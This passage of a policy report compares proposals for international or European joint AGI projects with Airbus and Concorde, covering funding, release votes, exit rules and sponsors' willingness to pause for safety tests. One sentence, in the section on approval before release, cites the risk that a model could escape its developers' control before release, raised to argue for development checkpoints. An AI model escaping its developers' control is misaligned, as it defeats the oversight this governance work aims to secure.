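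Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) aims instead to allow pauses of a few months at dangerous moments in the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and to keep any single country from controlling the result. Forethought defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. A US-led coalition would have a monopoly on developing it, which Forethought thinks would make the pauses possible, and several democracies would be in charge. Members would need the project's approval to train very large models elsewhere. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) also suggests a US-led project with allies, which would later absorb the remaining projects and seek agreements with adversaries.

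A project to catch up adds a competitor, which is the opposite of what a monopoly is supposed to do, but the two kinds of plan could interact. Forethought lists ways for allies to persuade the United States to share control, including threatening to build an "Airbus for AGI" and cut corners to go faster. If the threat failed and the allies carried it out, another developer would be rushing to build AGI.

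The usual model for a non-commercial project is CERN, the European physics laboratory, whose members pay for research and don't expect sales. *Building CERN for AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, applies this model to a group of European countries and partners such as Canada. *CERN for AI*, an earlier report the think tank published as the International Center for Future Generations, makes trustworthy AI the project's core mission.

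One scheme already has public funding. In *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), EuroHPC JU, a supercomputing partnership between the EU and national governments, invites companies and investors to build up to seven "gigafactories", very large computing centres for AI. The gigafactories would rent out computing power and AI services rather than develop a joint frontier model, but their terms are the best evidence of what European governments currently ask for.

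| Project | Who pays | Who owns it | Who votes on release | Where revenue goes | How a member leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Governments, through shares, advance orders, data and computing power | Open: perhaps a merged company, a cooperative or a federation | No rule in the main proposal | No rule in the main proposal | No exit terms in the main proposal, but a planned shutdown if the company fails |
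| Abecassis and colleagues | Members, in money or in kind | Members, in a form they would choose | Founders choose the method of release; no voting rule | Members share licensing rights, perhaps by contribution | No rule |
| Leicht | Mostly treasuries | Governments, with some private owners later | No rule | Treasuries can eventually sell shares | Early leavers lose their stake |
| Forethought | Members and other investors | US 52%, other founders 15%, other countries and investors 33% | Two thirds of votes, weighted by shares | Mostly to investors, by investment | No withdrawal clause |
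| EuroHPC JU gigafactories | Mostly private consortia | The consortia | Not applicable | The consortia | Binding national commitments |

### How large the bill could be

Leicht gives the fullest budget, a rough $500 billion over four years. He calls many of the figures guesses.

| Item | Estimate, $ billion |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 |
| Winning political support | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
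| Buying existing AI firms | 25 |
| Renting computing power at the start | 25 |
| Energy and grids | 13 |
| Access to foreign AI agents | 3 |
| Total | 486–511 |

The items add up to about $500 billion, though some of the details are doubtful. For example, Leicht allows about $10 billion for 150 senior researchers at $5 million to $8 million a year each, but their pay would total only $3 billion to $5 billion over four years.

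The $80 billion for political support is more than the whole payroll. It would pay for help with energy bills, compensation for people the project harms, and payments to regions that host data centres. Leicht calls this "effectively a package of bribes". It would give voters a reason to put up with the cost, much as factory jobs did for Airbus.

Abecassis and colleagues give much smaller figures. They project that the most expensive training run, the computation that produces a model, will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025. The leading computing cluster would cost $20.6 billion. But these figures are for one run and one cluster, and Abecassis and colleagues note that a leading lab may pay for several in a year.

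The two plans also differ on whether there is a cheaper way to reach the frontier. Abecassis and colleagues want to bet partly on new methods, and point out that DeepSeek and Mistral came fairly close to the leaders while spending less. Leicht replies that the low prices people quote for Chinese models leave out experiments and the AI agents that now do much of a lab's work. He also thinks a rival with more computing power would probably find any new method first. Leicht's figure seems the better guide to the cost of staying at the frontier, because it includes the continuous research required. The International Center for Future Generations suggests €30 billion to €35 billion over three years, or roughly a tenth of Leicht's annual spending.

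Tan and colleagues would start with a team of ten, who they think could build a first product in three months from existing open models, using about $150,000 of computing time. This would let governments test demand before committing much. But their commitment could still grow, as Britain's commitment to Concorde did in 1962.

### What governments would get back

Forethought's plan has the clearest financial terms. If the project paid out a profit of $100 billion, the United States would get $52 billion and the eight other founders would share $15 billion. Another $10 billion would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that had not trained very large models without permission or attacked members. These countries would share half of the money equally and half by population. Forethought includes this share to give outsiders a reason not to steal the technology or race to build it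 themselves. Later investors, including companies, would get the remaining $23 billion. The plan sets no target return or dividend date.

A monopoly would make delay much cheaper for these shareholders. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If members had invested that much and wanted a real return of 5% a year, a three-month pause would cost them about $12 billion, or only 1.2% of the investment. A company whose rival was three months behind could lose its lead in the same pause.

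But a monopoly is possible only if nearly every capable country stops competing. China is not among the founding countries Forethought proposes, although it could join later, and Forethought admits that leaving it out could lead to racing or conflict. The plan would also speed up AI development at first, because the project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than otherwise. Forethought accepts this in return for more control later. Any later slowdown would depend on shareholders who by then had a great deal of money at stake.

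In Leicht's proposal, governments would mainly be buying secure access to frontier AI, and a financial return would be a welcome extra. He compares the developer to a vital defence contractor that might also become a commercial success. If the developer did succeed commercially, treasuries could sell some of their shares.

Leicht sets no target for the value of those shares, but we can work out what a normal return would require. If governments spent $125 billion a year for four years and received no dividends, they would need shares worth about $670 billion in constant dollars four years after the spending ended to earn 5% a year after inflation. To earn 10%, also after inflation, they would need about $890 billion.

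Public ownership might reduce the pressure to sell at first. Leicht thinks the project could avoid addictive products and rapid job losses because it would not have to compete for consumers or impress investors. But he also says a frontier model stays ahead for only about three months, so the project would soon need revenue to pay for the next one. He suggests governments might have to protect the project's home market. A treasury preparing to sell shares would also care about sales and how the model compared with its rivals.

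Abecassis and colleagues reject commercial targets most explicitly. The partnership they propose would not have to pursue short-term profit or market share. Members would get guaranteed, cheap access to its models, and licensing rights that might depend on what they contributed.

The memo does predict that the project would find customers, though. It argues that valuable industries need control over AI tools and confidence in their reliability before using them widely, and that current developers don't fully meet this need. If that is right, governments could ask for sales without rewarding haste, because testing would be part of what customers were paying for. But the memo cites no orders or surveys to show how much customers would pay. Customers would also need a way to tell a reliable model from one that merely seemed reliable.

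Tan and colleagues want the company's long-term success to depend on competing with products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Managers would follow customers' needs instead of political favour, and there would be no permanent national quotas. This design is partly a response to failed European projects, and it is consistent with Airbus's trouble with work share. But they also want the company to put public value ahead of private profit, and suggest that its national bodies could operate as public utilities. They don't explain which aim would take priority if a release would increase sales but harm the public.

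### Who decides on a release

Forethought's voting rules come largely from Intelsat, the international body that built the first global satellite communications network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains how it worked. In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries signed an interim agreement. Members invested capital, paid for the service they used and earned a return. They also received contracts in proportion to their investment, but only if their firms were competitive on price and quality.

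Each member's share of the votes depended on its expected use, so the United States began with 60.1%. For fourteen kinds of important decision, it needed the support of members with another 12.5%. If members could not agree on a budget, contract or launch within 60 days, the additional share required fell to 8.5%, exactly the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan. European members could therefore delay these decisions, but could not block them permanently if those three countries sided with the United States.

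Intelsat launched a satellite in 1965 and covered every continent by 1969. The US government had wanted a quick victory over the Soviet Union in space. The telephone company AT&T was working on medium-altitude satellites, which were closer to ready, but the government preferred geosynchronous satellites, which stay above one point on the Earth, partly because they would serve developing countries better. A sponsor in a race may therefore accept a slower technology if it serves the sponsor's other aims.

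The government also protected Intelsat's revenue by pressing AT&T to favour satellites over new undersea cables. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade, then lost business to regional satellites and fibre-optic cables. Its members privatised it in 2001.

Under Forethought's plan for AGI, the United States could make ordinary decisions alone with its 52% share. Deploying a model or releasing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) would need two thirds of the votes. If all shares carried votes, the United States and the other founders would together have 67%, so they would need to agree almost unanimously or win support from later members.

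The actual threshold could be much lower, because the draft treaty has no rule for counting unsold or non-voting shares. Companies that buy shares get no votes, and the 23% of shares for later investors would go on sale in stages. If only the other 77% counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could release a model without any ally.

Forethought's summary of the plan includes a better safeguard that the draft treaty lacks. Two thirds of the nine founding members would also have to agree to major decisions, so the United States would need five others, and any four founders could stop a release. In both versions, the United States could veto a release on its own.

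These rules make it easier to hold a model back than to release it, but they give less protection against hurried development. The list of major decisions doesn't include the size and timing of training runs, so the United States could presumably set them alone, within a safety policy approved by two thirds of the votes. The treaty also doesn't define deployment. If using a model inside the project doesn't count as deployment, its developers could use it for AI research without a vote.

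None of the three catch-up plans has a voting rule for release. Leicht would have each government appoint a "project czar", a senior politician who would warn the developers when they were about to cross a political limit and warn governments when they were getting in the way. The czars would stay out of the technical work. Abecassis and colleagues leave it to the founders to decide whether to license a model, release it openly or run it centrally. Abecassis and colleagues also expect members' differing interests to make it harder to withhold the technology, which they count as an advantage because it would spread the benefits. Those differing interests could also make it harder to hold back a dangerous model.

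In the Centre for Future Generations' design, member countries would keep ultimate control, and two independent expert boards would advise them, one of them on scaling and deployment. A project like this would have less commercial reason to release a model early, but its members might still want the prestige of being first, as France and Britain did with Concorde.

### Leaving, and closing the project

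Leicht worries that the United States would try to buy off individual members, so under his proposal any member that left early would lose its stake. This penalty would be largest when the project was going well and few members wanted to leave. If the project was failing, the shares would be worth little, so a member would lose very little by leaving.

He also suggests that members irreversibly commit most of their money, researchers and infrastructure in advance. That would hold the coalition together much better, but a government without a vote could no longer stop paying, which is the easiest way for it to slow the project. Concorde's sponsors also had little way out, but their treaty didn't make them hand over the money in advance.

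Forethought's draft has no withdrawal clause, and doesn't explain what would happen to a departing member's shares. It mainly penalises countries that compete. A country that left would lose access to AI-related trade if it then trained a very large model without permission, but could presumably remain in good standing if it didn't. Each founder would have access to "kill switches" for the project's data centres, in case the United States tried to take them over. Members would have to replace the treaty within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner.

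Tan and colleagues give more thought to failure. They want clear milestones and a planned shutdown if the company doesn't grow or deliver. Concorde's sponsors would have benefited from such a rule, but it could add to the pressure to hurry. If a company will close unless it meets a sales target by a deadline, its managers have a strong reason to release a product before then. A milestone that also required safety tests would reduce this problem, but Tan and colleagues don't specify the milestones.

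Forethought is now less sure that its proposed project is a good idea. In a footnote, the newsletter version, *An international project to develop AGI*, gives more weight than before to the possibility that ordinary commercial incentives will be enough to make AI do what its developers intend. It also suggests that a sudden surge of progress from better software alone may be fairly mild. Both changes weaken the case for a monopoly whose main purpose is to allow pauses.

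### What the EU is asking for in practice

Governments would be customers of the EU's gigafactories. Under EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), private consortia would pay to build and run the sites, at an estimated cost of at least €4 billion to €5 billion each. The EU and national governments would buy computing time over five years. They expect competitive prices and large discounts for committing in advance, but they don't ask for loan repayments or a share of the profits.

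The EU would spend up to €500 million on each of four medium-sized sites and up to €1 billion on each of three large ones. Its contribution can't exceed 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment. Participating countries must at least match it. If they match it exactly, public money would cover at most about a third of that cost. EuroHPC JU expects more than €20 billion in private investment.

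Governments would own no shares through these contracts, but they would have some of the powers of a state that does. A public body would have to approve any major change in a gigafactory's ownership or purpose, as well as sensitive deals with customers from outside the EU. The tender also requires European control of the lead organisation. These conditions are mostly meant to keep foreign governments from interfering.

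The payment terms encourage speed. A consortium must start operating within 18 months of signing the contract, and it receives public payments only once it has started. A late data centre would cost its owners money, as a late aircraft did. But a rushed data centre is much less dangerous than a rushed frontier model, and the tender sets no deadline for training a frontier model.

Governments are freer to stop than the consortia are. The EU has firmly committed only €1 billion of a possible €5 billion, and the rest depends on its next budget. EuroHPC JU warned in guidance published before the tender that a consortium would probably face penalties or lose its contract if it failed to complete every funded phase. The same guidance made national commitments binding and gave governments no part in choosing the winners, which should make it harder for them to favour their own firms.

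The gigafactories could help a joint AI project, but less than its supporters hoped. Abecassis and colleagues expected five of them to have more than 100,000 advanced chips each by 2027. The tender's first phase requires 25,000 to 40,000 at each site, probably in the second half of 2028. At full size, all seven would have to provide the equivalent of at least 600,000 Nvidia H100 chips, while Leicht's project would need about 3 million chips that are newer and faster than the H100. The project would have to share the gigafactories with other customers, because under the tender, very large training runs get priority only "on a best-efforts basis".

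The gigafactories have already faced delays. EuroHPC JU originally wanted all bids by 12 November 2026. On 5 November it extended the deadline for medium-sized sites to 4 February 2027 so that national governments could finish their budget procedures, according to its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Bidding for the large sites closed on 3 December.

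## How far the lessons of airliners apply to frontier AI

Supporters of a joint AI project like to cite Airbus, and sceptics can answer with Concorde. Both comparisons are fairly weak evidence, because AI may differ from airliners in the features that made Airbus succeed and Concorde fail.

### Why patience worked for aircraft

In 2005 Paul Seabright, who had co-written the most favourable simulation of Airbus's entry, concluded in *National and European Champions* that governments mostly could not repeat Airbus's success in other industries, because aerospace is unusual. Its fixed costs are high, the cost of building each aircraft falls a lot as output grows, and rival products are fairly similar. Airlines want to carry a given number of passengers a given distance, safely and on as little fuel as possible. A manufacturer therefore knows roughly what to build, and mainly needs money and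 persistence.

For this reason, Seabright thought that a soft budget constraint could help in aerospace. Sponsors who keep paying through years of poor sales give a newcomer time to get its costs down. The same support is less useful in an industry where companies have to guess what customers will want. Of the 300 independent carmakers in the United States in 1900, 297 did not survive long. Seabright put computer hardware and most kinds of software among the industries where firms come and go, as they did in carmaking.

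The argument about patience can't fully explain Concorde, which came from the same industry and had even more patient sponsors. Seabright answers that engineers drove Concorde's design and customers drove Airbus's. Patience seems to have helped in aerospace only when airlines wanted the aircraft.

### Choosing projects and ending them

Seabright knew of no rigorous evidence that company executives choose projects better than public officials. Private firms had produced failures such as Enron and WorldCom. But he thought markets were much better at ending failing projects, because politicians face pressure from voters and lobbyists to continue them and so tend to wait until the failure is spectacular.

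Ending failures is valuable. Seabright cites a study of British manufacturing from 1980 to 1992, in which half the growth in labour productivity came from better factories replacing worse ones. But that study didn't compare governments with private owners, so he bases his claim that politicians are slow to close projects on examples and on what economists generally believe about political pressure.

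Governments do sometimes abandon joint projects. In June 2026 the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, dropped the joint fighter that Airbus and Dassault had been quarrelling over. The fighter was part of a programme launched in 2017, according to AFP's *Merz, Macron agree to halt FCAS fighter jet plan*. The Jerusalem Post's *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project* lists disputes over control of the next phase and access to intellectual property, and widely differing requirements for the aircraft.

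This is only a partial exception to Seabright's rule. The governments took nine years, kept other parts of the programme, and stopped because the companies could not work together, so the decision is weak evidence of whether they would have ended a project that was merely a bad investment. Two days later, Euronews' *German-led fighter jet consortium launches after FCAS collapse* (2026) reported that Airbus and seven other firms were launching a German-backed fighter of their own, so the end of the joint project had produced a new competitor.

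### Airliners and frontier AI compared

The history of airliners suggests that patient public funding can build a competitor, and that sponsors' demands did little to rush safety work. The table shows whether each difference between airliners and AI strengthens or weakens these lessons for a joint AI project.

| Feature | How frontier AI differs | Patient funding can build a competitor | Sponsors do little to rush safety work |
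|---|---|---|---|
| Development time | Months between models, instead of years | Weaker | Weaker |
| Cost | Much higher for a whole project | Mixed | Weaker |
| Ageing | Products lose value within a year or two | Weaker | Weaker |
| Copying | Much easier | Mixed | Mixed |
| Military value | More direct | Stronger | Weaker |
| Rivals | More of them | Weaker | Weaker |
| Approval before release | Usually none | Little effect | Weaker |

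The A320 took about four years from launch to service, and Concorde about thirteen from treaty to service. Tan and colleagues put the pace of frontier AI at roughly one release a quarter. Leicht thinks a joint project might deploy its first frontier model within about two years, but that the model would stay at the frontier for only about three months. Three months was about 2% of Concorde's development time, but it could be a developer's entire lead in AI.

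Aircraft also earn money for much longer than AI models do. Britain got back the cash it had lent for the A320 about nine years after the aircraft entered service. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimates that the price of using a cheap AI model halves every 1.1 years. At that rate, the price after nine years would be about 0.3% of the original. Tan and colleagues suggest that a publicly owned AI utility should recover its investment in two or three years. A delay of a few months would matter far more to a lender on those terms than it did to Airbus's lenders.

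AI's high fixed costs partly fit Seabright's argument, since they keep out competitors without rich backers. But Leicht estimates the cost at $500 billion over four years, enough to develop twenty A380s. Sponsors who have spent that much are likely to want revenue soon and may lose patience.

Governments are spending far less. On 2 December 2026 France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Finland, Luxembourg and the Netherlands launched a joint AI research laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), with the European Commission, according to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). It will combine public computing power with private investment. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) describes it as a non-profit with €800 million of private commitments over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts its initial funding at over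 €1 billion and its expected start in the second quarter of 2027. That is well under 1% of Leicht's budget. EFAI might do useful research, but if Leicht is even roughly right, it can't stay at the frontier on that money.

Falling unit costs are a less reliable advantage in AI than in aerospace. A planemaker's costs fall as its own workers gain experience, which favours the largest producer. Du finds that AI prices have fallen about 600-fold since 2020, but much of that presumably came from better chips and methods that rivals could use too. A new AI developer that waited patiently for its costs to fall would therefore gain less protection from rivals than a new planemaker would.

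It is also less clear what to build for AI than for airliners. *State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on the AI marketplace OpenRouter, found that models priced 10% lower had only about 0.5–0.7% more usage. Irwin and Pavcnik estimate that cutting an airliner's price by 10% would raise its market share by about 20%. The two figures measure different things, and the AI figure is probably too low because better models tend to cost more. But even if correcting for that raised it sixfold, as it did for aircraft, it would be only 3–4%. Customers seem to see bigger differences between AI models than between airliners, so Seabright's condition that the products be similar probably doesn't hold.

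Nobody in 1965 could simply copy a Boeing 707, as Tan and colleagues point out, but a new AI company can start from a published model. Leicht adds that researchers take their employers' methods with them when they change jobs. A joint project could catch up faster by using published models and hiring researchers from its rivals, but it could later lose its own advantage if competitors did the same.

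So far, copying hasn't ruined the leaders. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites mid-2025 data in which models with published weights reached about 90% of the performance of closed ones and cost $0.23 per million tokens (the fragments of text that models process), against $1.86 for closed models. Closed models still had about 80% of usage on OpenRouter. That could make a sponsor less afraid of copying, but it also makes being among the leaders more valuable.

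Du's figures show more companies competing. The index of concentration he uses, which adds up the squares of each firm's percentage share of the market, fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years. That is equivalent to going from about two equal-sized firms to about five. Airbus and Boeing's 2026 deliveries score about 5,000 on the same index. A new AI developer would have to share the profits with more rivals, any of which might release first.

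Airliners had some military value, mainly because building them kept aerospace firms in business and preserved their skills. A frontier model may be directly useful to an army or an intelligence service. This strengthens the case that governments would be patient and keep paying when sales are poor. It also makes delay look dangerous if a hostile country is working on a similar model.

Frontier AI has no approval system like aircraft certification, which limited how much a manufacturer could hurry. Certification at release would also come too late for some AI risks. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that someone could steal a model, or a model could escape its developers' control, before release. For a project run by the US government, she proposes checkpoints during development. Developers would have to present positive evidence of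 safety before moving to the next stage, and an expert board could refuse permission. The idea is sensible, though a board inside the project might face more pressure than a separate regulator does, and even the FAA missed the main fault in the 737 MAX.

### Whether to wait three months

After a joint project finishes a model, its safety team might ask for three more months of tests. How much each sponsor would lose by agreeing depends on what that sponsor had asked of the project.

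| Demand | Three-month delay with a close rival | Three-month delay with no rival | Ending the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment from sales | Costly | Costs a little interest | Hard, because lenders lose future payments |
| Market share | Costly, perhaps permanently | Costs nothing | Easier if it misses the target |
| National work share | Costs almost nothing | Costs almost nothing | Hard, because each country loses work |
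| National prestige | Costly if being first matters | Costs little unless an election is near | Hard, because ministers must admit failure |

Suppose the sponsors are repaid through a 10% levy on the model's sales. If the model earned $8 billion a month for the three months it was the best available, and $2 billion a month for the next nine, until a newer model replaced it, revenue would total $42 billion and the levy $4.2 billion. If a rival is three months behind and won't wait, a three-month delay eliminates the lead, cutting revenue to $18 billion and the levy to $1.8 billion. With no rival, the project earns the same $42 billion three months later. At 5% interest, as with Forethought's monopoly, waiting then costs only about 1.2%, or roughly $50 million of the levy.

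These amounts are invented, but they show how much a rival affects the commercial case for testing. If a failure would cost the project $100 billion, the tests pay for themselves when they have about a 0.5% chance of preventing it without a rival, but at least a 24% chance with one. The project would demand even stronger reasons for testing if other people bore most of the harm.

Aircraft makers can delay a release with less risk of losing customers because airlines order years in advance. Many of them waited for Boeing's long-delayed 737 MAX 10. Most AI customers pay by the month or by usage, so they can leave during a delay. A loan with a fixed repayment date, like the ones for part of Britain's A320 loan, would also push managers to release on time, even if they had no competitors. Repayment through a levy would require no payment before release.

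A demand for market share creates the most pressure. Customers who choose a rival's model during the three months may connect it to their other software and write instructions and tests for it. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* gives such switching costs as a reason the leading American labs keep their customers. Customers can still switch, as the startup Lindy reportedly did when it moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, but it may take a large difference in price. A sponsor with a market share target would therefore expect some of the loss to last. Without a rival, the project would have the whole market whenever it released the model.

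A sales target does make a project easier to end. Several British ministers wanted one for Concorde in 1968 for that reason.

A government that joins an AI project mainly to secure work at home has little reason to object to three months of safety tests, because researchers and data-centre staff would keep their jobs during them. When Airbus's A380 was two years late and $2 billion over budget, AviationPros quoted a columnist who complained that the project's French and German partners cared more about dividing the work than about selling aircraft. The complaint is one-sided, but partners with those priorities would not rush a safety test.

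Sponsors might agree to a three-month pause, but they would resist closing the project, as Benn did with Concorde in 1974, when up to 21,000 British jobs were at stake. Work share would therefore become a serious obstacle if the tests showed that the whole line of development was too dangerous.

**National prestige.** Some prestige comes from being first, as Concorde's sponsors hoped to be, and delay puts that at risk. But politicians can also gain prestige just by paying for something conspicuous. *"Wasteful" Public Spending and State Aid Control* (Dewatripont and Seabright, 2005) uses a mathematical model to explain why sensible voters might reward such spending.

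In a simple version of their model, a project costs 10 and is worth 12 to the public if it is good or 6 if it is bad. Voters can't tell which before the next election, but they can see whether a politician funds it. Funding it improves her chance of re-election, and that improvement is worth 7 to her. A politician who gives the public benefit a weight of 60% will fund even the bad project, because 3.6 plus 7 is more than 10, but one who gives it a weight of 40% will not, because 2.4 plus 7 is less than 10. Voters may still be right to prefer the first politician, because she tries harder to find good projects.

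In this model, politicians get credit for funding the project before anyone knows whether it works. This prestige gives them a reason to keep the project going, but not to hurry it. Even without a rival, an approaching election could create a deadline if ministers wanted to announce a finished AI system before the vote. The evidence for the model is limited. Dewatripont and Seabright mention Concorde as a suggestive example, but accept that such examples are hard to evaluate.

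Their model also suggests a way to make delay easier. National politicians sometimes privately welcome it when the European Commission blocks a wasteful subsidy, because they have already shown voters that they tried. An independent board with the power to order more tests could likewise let ministers support the AI project in public while the board takes the blame for the delay.

Removing all rivals would keep the cost of the three-month delay low under almost any demand, but it would do little to make the project easier to end. It might make ending it harder, since customers would have no other supplier. The monopoly also might not last. The joint fighter had a German-backed successor within days, and a country that left a joint AI project could likewise start its own.

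### Famous projects and forgotten ones

Concorde and Airbus can't show how often joint projects succeed, because people remember them for how they turned out. If European governments had started forty joint ventures since 1960, the two most famous might well be one great success and one expensive failure, whether four or twenty of the forty had succeeded.

Less famous ventures provide a partial check on the lessons of Airbus and Concorde. West Germany and the Netherlands backed the VFW-Fokker 614, a short-haul jet. Airlines preferred cheap propeller aircraft on regional routes, and Works in Progress reports that the project collapsed when it lost its state aid in 1977. In 1973 French, Dutch and German companies formed Unidata to build mainframe computers to compete with IBM's. Unidata had no clear leader, each partner promoted its own hardware and software, and engineers duplicated one another's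 work. The venture collapsed within two years.

Both ended much more cleanly than Concorde, which suggests that sponsors usually become less trapped than Concorde's did. Concorde is famous partly because nobody stopped it. Unidata is also a warning for anyone planning to combine several national AI labs, because it was a computing venture and failed for lack of central control.

But Works in Progress picked these two as examples of failure, so we can't estimate a success rate from them either. A better study would list every joint venture that European governments agreed to fund over some period, before looking at the results. It would record what the sponsors asked for, how long they kept paying and whether the project was late. Even that list would leave out ventures that governments discussed and sensibly rejected.

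### The case for Airbus as a guide

Tan and colleagues make the best case for using Airbus as a guide. Airbus's founders faced enormous entry costs and two dominant American firms in an industry of obvious strategic importance, and frontier AI looks much the same. They cite a RAND study that concluded the largest AI models have the features of a natural monopoly, where one firm can serve the market more cheaply than several. If so, private latecomers will struggle to raise enough money, and patient governments may be the only realistic source of another competitor.

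The falling concentration in Du's data is evidence against a natural monopoly, which should become more concentrated over time. Airbus also had a few large customers, some of them state airlines whose governments could encourage a first order. Tan and colleagues accept that AI has far more customers and that governments can't organise demand for it as easily. Governments might secure early revenue for the project by buying its models and protecting its home market, as Leicht suggests, but companies would suffer if they had to use a worse model.

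However, Works in Progress argues that governments are better at supporting firms in established markets where technology improves slowly. Seabright made a similar point about computers, writing that if national champions had dominated the industry in the 1970s, "we would all still be using mainframes".

Supporters of a joint project can fairly reply that Seabright was writing in 2005 about software that small firms could produce cheaply. By Leicht's estimate, a project that aims to reach the frontier costs far more than developing an airliner, so AI no longer closely resembles the software industry Seabright had in mind. But AI still changes quickly and unpredictably despite its high costs. A joint project would need patient funding and the ability to change its plans every few months, and Airbus offers little guidance on how to combine the two.

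Airbus is therefore a poor guide to whether a joint AI project would make money. It is a better guide to how the sponsors would behave, because some of them would be the same governments, with similar voters and treasuries. A government that lends money and is repaid through a levy on sales has an interest in sales whatever the product is, and ministers will probably want work at home, whether that means building wings or data centres. But no French or British minister in 1962 thought that a country might lose a war for lack of a supersonic airliner. A minister who believes that about AI may accept much higher costs and much less testing.
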